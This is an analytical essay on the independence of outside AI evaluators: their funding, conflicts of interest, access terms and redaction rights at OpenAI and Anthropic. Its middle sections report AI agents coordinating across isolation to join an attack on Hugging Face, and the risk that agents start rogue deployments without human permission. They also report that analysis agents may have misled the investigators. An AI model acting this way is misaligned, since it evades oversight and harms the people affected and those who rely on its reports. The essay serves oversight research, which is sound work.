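| SecureBio | Nonprofit | — | Four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release | Tests models for OpenAI | Discloses conflicts under AEF-1 |
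| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Grants and commissions | — | OpenAI funded its FrontierMath test | — |
| Accenture, with Faculty | Public company | Anthropic, for this work | Employee-like access | Joint business group with Anthropic | Press release silent on the joint group |
| Vals AI | Startup | Investors and customers | — | — | — |

### METR's money

METR runs on donations and names many of its donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organizer. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people from Jane Street, a trading firm. METR also receives some money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's long-term survival. The UK's AI Security Institute is also a donor, so agreement between METR and the institute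 is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks, which provides a small part of its income.

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Refusing those donations probably costs it a lot of money, because many of those employees hold valuable shares and some worry about AI risk.

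The public record supports METR on the main point. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, or 99.7% of its revenue. The rest came from investments, and METR reported no income from selling services. The summary does not name the donors, so it does not show whether any of them worked for a developer.

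Commitments to METR reported in August 2026 came to about $71 million, roughly five times the 2024 figure, though pledges can cover several years. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, and at that rate the new money would last more than eight years. METR has grown since then and will spend it faster, but an evaluator with years of funding can afford to refuse a bad contract.

The tax filing also counts against the idea that METR's staff are motivated mainly by money. The organization's best-paid employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, well below what a strong AI researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Skeptics have a better reason to distrust METR because of its staff's beliefs than because of their pay.

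Developers do give METR free tokens and access to unreleased models. METR acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that these create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who controls the resources behind AI evaluations, mainly in Africa. To judge this kind of dependence, they usefully ask whether a provider could withdraw each resource at will. By that test, a charitable grant belongs to the evaluator for as long as it lasts, while a company's free credits belong to it only partly. METR could now buy many of the tokens it gets for free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model, because no developer has to sell it.

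METR also has personal ties to AI developers. It has disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project it was reporting on had close personal relationships with developers' staff. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

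Epoch AI was late to disclose an important tie to OpenAI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had written for it. Epoch did not publish the problems, so that the answers would stay out of models' training data. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

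Tamay Besiroglu, who helped run Epoch, said it had made a mistake. Its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians contributing problems. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

That promise covers training on the problems, which is the most obvious way to cheat, but a company with the answers can gain an advantage in other ways. It can run its model with several setups, check each against the solutions, and announce the best score. AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring to avoid a similar mistake. A company that sees its scores in private can also choose when to publish them. OpenAI may have done none of this, and nobody has shown that it trained on the problems.

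Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on those than on the others, readers would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had used the solutions it did have. But 50 problems can reveal only a large gap, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would usually score between about 13% and 37% on them.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI's earlier score was dishonest, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch was using an updated set of problems. The result still counts in Epoch's favor because it embarrassed a funder.

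Weeks before the o3 announcement, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned that when companies test models on private questions, financial incentives can bias the tests even if the testers act in good faith. Its main example was Scale AI, but the warning also fits Epoch fairly well. If Epoch had named its funder in November, readers could have discounted the o3 score from the start. Because they learned of the tie afterwards, some had reason to wonder what else Epoch had agreed not to mention.

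### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as the first firm whose evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

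Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. Since December 2025, the two companies have run a joint business group that encourages other companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture referred it to press releases that did not mention the issue, and Anthropic did not respond.

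On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition unless the joint group counts as insignificant business.

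The conflict of interest could influence Faculty's findings without anyone giving an improper order. If Faculty's staff report that Claude deceives its users, Accenture's consultants will find Claude harder to sell, and Anthropic may not renew the evaluation contract. Both incentives favor a reassuring report about Claude's conduct, but a report that Claude is alarmingly good at hacking might help sales.

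Readers should therefore weigh Accenture's reports by their subject and by whether they reassure or alarm. Suppose a reader gives Accenture an even chance of being honest and assumes it gains from reassurance about conduct. On the simple model of trust set out earlier, a clean report should shift the reader's odds by a factor of 1.8, and a report of serious misconduct by a factor of 5.

Accenture has a decent reply on dependence, though I have not seen it make the argument.

 

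Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so it would easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small evaluator with one large customer might not. It also has the staff for work on this scale. Anthropic's share of the investment averages $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. In October a METR team began similar work inside Anthropic with METR's own funding. Because the two evaluators have different funders, each has some chance of exposing the other's mistakes or favoritism toward Anthropic.

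### Donors, colleagues and shared beliefs

Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors has some basis. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has been a main source of money for the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic.

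It is harder to say which result such donors would want. If Sacks is right, they want alarming results, because alarm leads to regulation that helps Anthropic. A pessimist could equally suspect them of wanting reassuring ones, since a finding that stopped Anthropic from releasing a model would cost its investors money. The ties matter more when several evaluators agree, because agreement is weaker evidence when the evaluators share donors.

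People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni moved to OpenAI from Apollo Research, and Tomek Korbak moved there from the UK's AI Security Institute. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that this is hard to avoid, because people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

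Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe two ways that staff moves between developers and testers can distort a result. A tester who used to work for a developer may still hold shares that they can't yet sell, and one who hopes to join a developer may go easy on a future employer.

Shared beliefs are the hardest tie to measure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often hold similar views of AI risk. The researchers feared an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organizations and want evaluators to spend more time on everyday harms, so this criticism does not come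 only from skeptics of catastrophic risk.

METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings. A skeptic can reasonably suspect that people who joined METR to look for danger will be quick to find it.

METR's record is the best answer to suspicions of bias. In its reviews of March, May and October 2026, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but criticized the company's reasoning each time. An organization bent on alarm would have been unlikely to accept the conclusion, and one anxious to please Anthropic would have been tempted to leave out the criticism. No single bias explains both well, though a determined critic could explain away either one, and three reviews of one company are a small sample.

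The wider field is also more varied than the word "monoculture" suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of private auditors for AI companies. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, all of which would gain work from the system, as well as Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

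### The charge that evaluators depend on goodwill

Pessimists have stronger evidence for their complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

SecureBio's experience supports his point. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

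Contact with evaluators can also be risky for a developer's staff. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, including Balesni and Korbak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak both believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

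Some pessimists object to evaluation organizations altogether. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the stated aims of METR and AISI to argue against such organizations, and contrasts their work with slowing down AI progress. Anton Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat scary test results to their own advantage, which puts evaluators under suspicion of collaborating with them. Skeptics who call warnings about AI marketing could share that suspicion.

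Evaluators can reply that if they refused poor terms, the public would have only the developer's own tests. That argument is persuasive as long as they publish the terms, as SecureBio did, because readers can then give less weight to a four-day test. It is much weaker if a developer can advertise an outside evaluation while the evaluator keeps quiet about how little it could do. The evidence so far shows that developers' power has limited what evaluators can test, but not that an evaluator has changed a finding to keep its access. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change.

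### Remedies and what they cost

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it. Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay market rates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo will not accept pay that depends on the outcome, or grants or investments from organizations it tests. This policy satisfies the open letter's rule on payment, which does not bar ordinary fees. Customers' wishes may influence an evaluator that charges fees, and donors' beliefs may influence one that relies on donations. Donations also leave charities paying to test the systems of some of the world's richest companies.

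AEF-1 relies on disclosure. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's access, resources, time and independence of analysis, and it includes questions about conflicts of interest. An evaluator can adopt it now, without a new law or anyone's permission. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and skeptics and pessimists will disagree about how much it matters.

Under the guidance in AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it, which removes one conflict of interest entirely. Brundage and colleagues add cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Each rule shrinks an already small pool of experts, and a strict one might exclude the former employee who knows where a developer's tests are weakest. None of the rules addresses friendship, belief or the hope of a job five years later.

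Developers' efforts to protect their secrets could make evaluators more dependent on them. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. That would reduce leaks, but it could also leave a small evaluator with a single client, one of the conflicts that Koivula and Tlaie warn about.

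The more ambitious proposals would stop developers from choosing their evaluators. If five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, a developer that tries all five has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. Few developers could do this openly, but a developer can learn which evaluators are lenient and hire one of them.

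Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for testing without choosing the tester. Companies would have to pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale. An administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators help govern would assign a qualified evaluator to each job and pay it. Part of the fund would go to repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they test, a rule that Accenture's present arrangement would probably break.

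This would weaken the developer's hold over the evaluator, but it would give power to whoever runs the fund. Sacks might distrust an administrator drawn from the same community as METR, and pessimists might distrust one that the White House appoints. An assigned evaluator may also know less about a particular model than one that has studied it for years. Evidence from other industries on how well assigned auditors work is mixed and needs separate treatment.

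Without a law, companies could still fund testers by paying into an independent trust. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the board members' contracts are with the trust, not Meta. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta for later payments.

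No payment scheme addresses evaluators' ideology. Kalkar and colleagues argue that neutral evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not determine their findings in advance. They suggest borrowing a check from forensic laboratories, which can add simulated cases to examiners' ordinary work without telling them. For example, an accrediting body could give evaluators an old model with known abilities under a new name. Skilled testers might recognize it, but if they did not, skeptics could use their false alarms to measure bias without having to judge anyone's motives.

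### What the laws and the White House Accord require

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. Much will depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted. A strict reading could exclude any firm that depends on developers' fees, so someone else would have to pay for the audits, while a loose reading could admit a firm that has a joint business group with a developer.

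California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register helps the public identify auditors but does not make them independent.

The White House Accord's promise of "an independent external auditor or evaluator" is voluntary and does not define independence. Accenture or METR could serve as Anthropic's auditor under that wording, even though METR would work under much stricter rules.

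Congress has considered going further. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. A separate discussion draft from June would make CAISI mainly responsible for licensing. CAISI, whose staff may now answer to the White House, would then largely decide which evaluators are acceptable.

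## Settling what the tester may see and publish

A tester can usually examine an unreleased model only on terms the developer accepts. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

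The companies have some reason to worry about secrets, because facts that help an outsider judge a model's danger, such as how the company trained it, would also help a competitor. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, as it explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

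### What an agreement has to settle

A developer and a tester have to settle at least eight things, and each affects how far readers can believe the result:

- The models and internal data. A tester with only the public version can't easily tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Versions without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and training records all help.
- Testing time. A clean result means little if the tester had to hurry.
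- Conversations with staff. Employees know about worries and failed tests that nobody wrote down. If managers choose who may talk, a pessimist will suspect that they kept the critics away.
- The choice of testers. A developer that can reject individual testers can keep out the ones most likely to find something.
- Redaction. Almost everything a tester learns inside a company is confidential, so a right to remove confidential information can reach nearly any finding. A short list of categories, fixed in advance, does less harm.
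- Veto. If the developer can block a report, a reassuring one is weaker evidence, because an alarming one might never have appeared.
- Disclosure of redactions. If the tester may say where the cuts are and whether they matter, readers can doubt one passage instead of the whole report.
- Disputes. Someone has to decide what happens when the developer calls a fact secret and the tester calls it essential.

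Developers and testers settled these terms very differently in 2026.

| Arrangement | What the testers saw | Time and staff contact | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Best internal models, with raw reasoning, and other non-public information | A four-week assessment window | Developers could remove non-public information or leave silently, but could not block the report |
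| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Six days on site, nine researchers interviewed | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR inside Anthropic | Most internal systems | Staff encouraged to share information | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
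| Transluce inside OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves | No public results on internal-only models |

The developer could choose its testers in every case, and no public terms name an outside arbitrator. When the parties disagree about a redaction, a tester can do no more than complain in public.

### METR's pilot with four developers

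These arrangements grew out of informal ones. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing, but it had no formal arrangements with them. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR tested the internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

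METR openly described a large gap in the agreement. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth started and left. If a company left because its private report was bad, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships had shaped its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

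The report's redaction statement needs careful reading for the same reason. It says that, apart from noted exceptions, no other redactions were important to METR's conclusions. The companies had also removed some interesting supporting details that METR didn't mention individually, so the statement doesn't mean that nothing else was missing.

These pressures all pushed toward a milder report. METR found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents did not have the means to make such deployments very hard to stop. A skeptic should give the first finding some extra weight because METR reached it despite these pressures, and a pessimist can fairly discount the second.

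The gain in independence did not carry over to other work. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR's summary of that evaluation (2026) opens with a note explaining this. The note lets readers give the result less weight from the start, though it doesn't make the result more reliable.

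### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a much smaller one, with three investigators, two days on site and seven questions.

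Six of the questions resembled ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehavior. The agreement did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. Pessimists care most about several of the omitted questions, because the answers would bear on future models.

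The investigators' two days became six, over three visits, and the extra time changed what they could see. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That set contained too many attackers to show how many agents had declined to join. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

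The investigators checked how much of the relevant activity the second set covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity. A tester who sees only what a developer hands over can use such a check to catch selective evidence, provided the agreement gives access to a second record that the developer would have trouble trimming to match.

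Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation's terms were restrictive, but its findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI.

The terms left the finding less certain than it could have been. The investigators could not question the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. Because they had so much to read in so little time, they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found that these agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that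 the model had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and the report marks the redaction. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions but disclosed, as Reuters noted, that worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident had influenced their drafting.

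### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators. He wrote that managers objected to how he had communicated with METR but did not give details or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

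OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

OpenAI's and Korbak's accounts are partly compatible. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organization. OpenAI may have treated as a leak something Korbak considered an ordinary part of his job. In that case, they disagree about what he was allowed to share, although Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor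 its models' reasoning. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

A written rule on what staff may discuss with evaluators would give the remaining employees less reason to keep quiet. So would the protection from retaliation that the evaluators demand in their open letter.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's arrangement of October 15, six METR employees embedded at the company have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

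Anthropic is building three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in this tier.
2. The second tier provides more information. Its evaluators can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute publicly.
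3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR has it.

Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. New evaluators do make mistakes, but a skeptic or a pessimist could see this arrangement as a probation in which the developer rewards agreeable testers. A published rule for ending the probation, based on competence and security, would address that suspicion better than case-by-case decisions.

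METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it generally tries to share it when the stakes justify it. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered. Redactions could soon appear in METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic.

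Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's work against the evidence, so an error by the team's six members may go uncorrected.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement, because banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen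 all week.

Krell's point weakens a broad reassurance more than a specific criticism. Small teams can find a lot. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. But if six people find nothing wrong, readers need to know which parts of the company they examined.

### OpenAI's pilot and the promise behind it

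OpenAI's pilot of November 16 gives each of its four assessors a separate job. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

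The critics who said this fell short of Sam Altman's September promise pointed to specific limits. Assessors can have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before talking to anyone else. They can't read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that unrestricted interviews "help you find your blind spots", according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, Pravda.ru's rewrite of NPR's story. Korbak said OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

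Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main facts come from announcements by the assessors and OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

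Apollo's terms are better than the criticism suggests in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

Its rule on conversations is more restrictive. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, which a skeptic should welcome, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish true claims that no record supports.

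OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also cited the lack of industry standards, which explains why the terms vary but not why they fall short of a promise Altman had made two months earlier. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was happening despite Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

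Mowshowitz thought people should be happy that the pilot was happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and its partners were credible, but should also say clearly that it did not meet Altman's commitment. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary function. He accepted that OpenAI was plausibly meeting its much weaker promise under the White House Accord. Nathan Calvin likewise called the projects reasonable collaborations if they lead to something broader.

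Time limits will matter too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Apollo's four months are a large improvement on that. Transluce has six weeks now, and the two parties plan another eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027.

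### What readers lose when testers see more

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to test them. Anyone who doubts the results of that kind of test can rerun it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the Hugging Face transcripts in that way, although they were much more informative about what went wrong.

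Skeptics and pessimists have reason to weigh this loss differently. Suppose one tester uses only a public model and publishes everything, so readers can repeat the work without having to trust anyone. With this limited access, the test detects a dangerous ability 30% of the time when it exists. Another tester works inside the developer and detects it 90% of the time, but readers can't see the evidence. Both tests wrongly report the ability 5% of the time when it doesn't exist.

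The skeptic initially puts the chance of danger at 5%, and the pessimist puts it at 60%. Both give the inside tester an even chance of being honest, but the skeptic assumes that a dishonest tester would always report danger, while the pessimist assumes it would always report safety.

| Report | After the public test | After the inside test |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic reads an alarming result | 24% | 9% |
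| Pessimist reads a reassuring result | 52.5% | 46% |

The skeptic learns more from the public test, and would prefer the inside test only if the chance that its tester was honest were above about 89%. The pessimist would prefer the inside test if that chance were above about 30%. These thresholds differ because the public test seldom raises a false alarm but usually misses the danger.

A developer could reduce the conflict by letting insiders search widely and then publishing any alarming result in a form that others can reproduce on a released model. This would work for an ability such as hacking, but not for a single incident or for an ability that would be dangerous to demonstrate publicly.

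When evidence has to stay secret, an outside reviewer can check the redactions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. In its public review, METR judged the company's redactions against four criteria. METR's approval would do little to persuade a skeptic who distrusts METR, so the skeptic would need to help choose who reads the unredacted text.

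## Agreeing on the test with both camps beforehand

Instead of only helping to choose who reads secret evidence, the two camps could design the whole test together.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test before anyone knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed this as an alternative to trading hostile critiques in journals.

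Kahneman tried this approach in a dispute with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In Kahneman's earlier experiments, people had often judged a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination cannot be more likely. Hertwig thought that some people had misread the word "and", and suggested two clearer phrases, "and are" and "who are". Their written predictions agreed about "who are" but differed about "and are". Hertwig had also claimed that the error would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. That change alone did not remove the error with any of the phrases.

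The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania helps scholars in entrenched disputes work this way. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), one completed example, tested three hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how readily people update their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers ran two studies with 6,181 participants in total and registered both in advance, as researchers do with drug trials.

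For a test of an AI model, the procedure would have seven steps:

1. State a claim narrow enough for a result to contradict it.
2. Choose a tester, and an arbiter for disputes, whom both camps accept.
3. Fix the task and what the model's results will be compared with.
4. Fix the elicitation effort, including who does it, for how long and with what tools.
5. Fix the threshold, and say which results will count as inconclusive.
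6. Have each side write down what it will conclude from each outcome.
7. Run the test and publish the result, whatever it is.

Developers' tests often leave out the sixth step, as OpenAI's biology tests of o3 did.

Kahneman had modest hopes for the participants themselves. "People don't change their minds," says Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on the method.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

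In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the most thorough attempt to bring skeptics and pessimists together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 pessimists. In an earlier tournament, each skeptic had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

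Over eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and in paired video calls, where each summarized the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
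|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Pessimists | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The study's abstract gives only the final medians, 20% and 0.12%, which readers could mistake for the starting positions. The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the pessimists moved. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited the attention AI had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, so the discussions probably had less effect than the table suggests.

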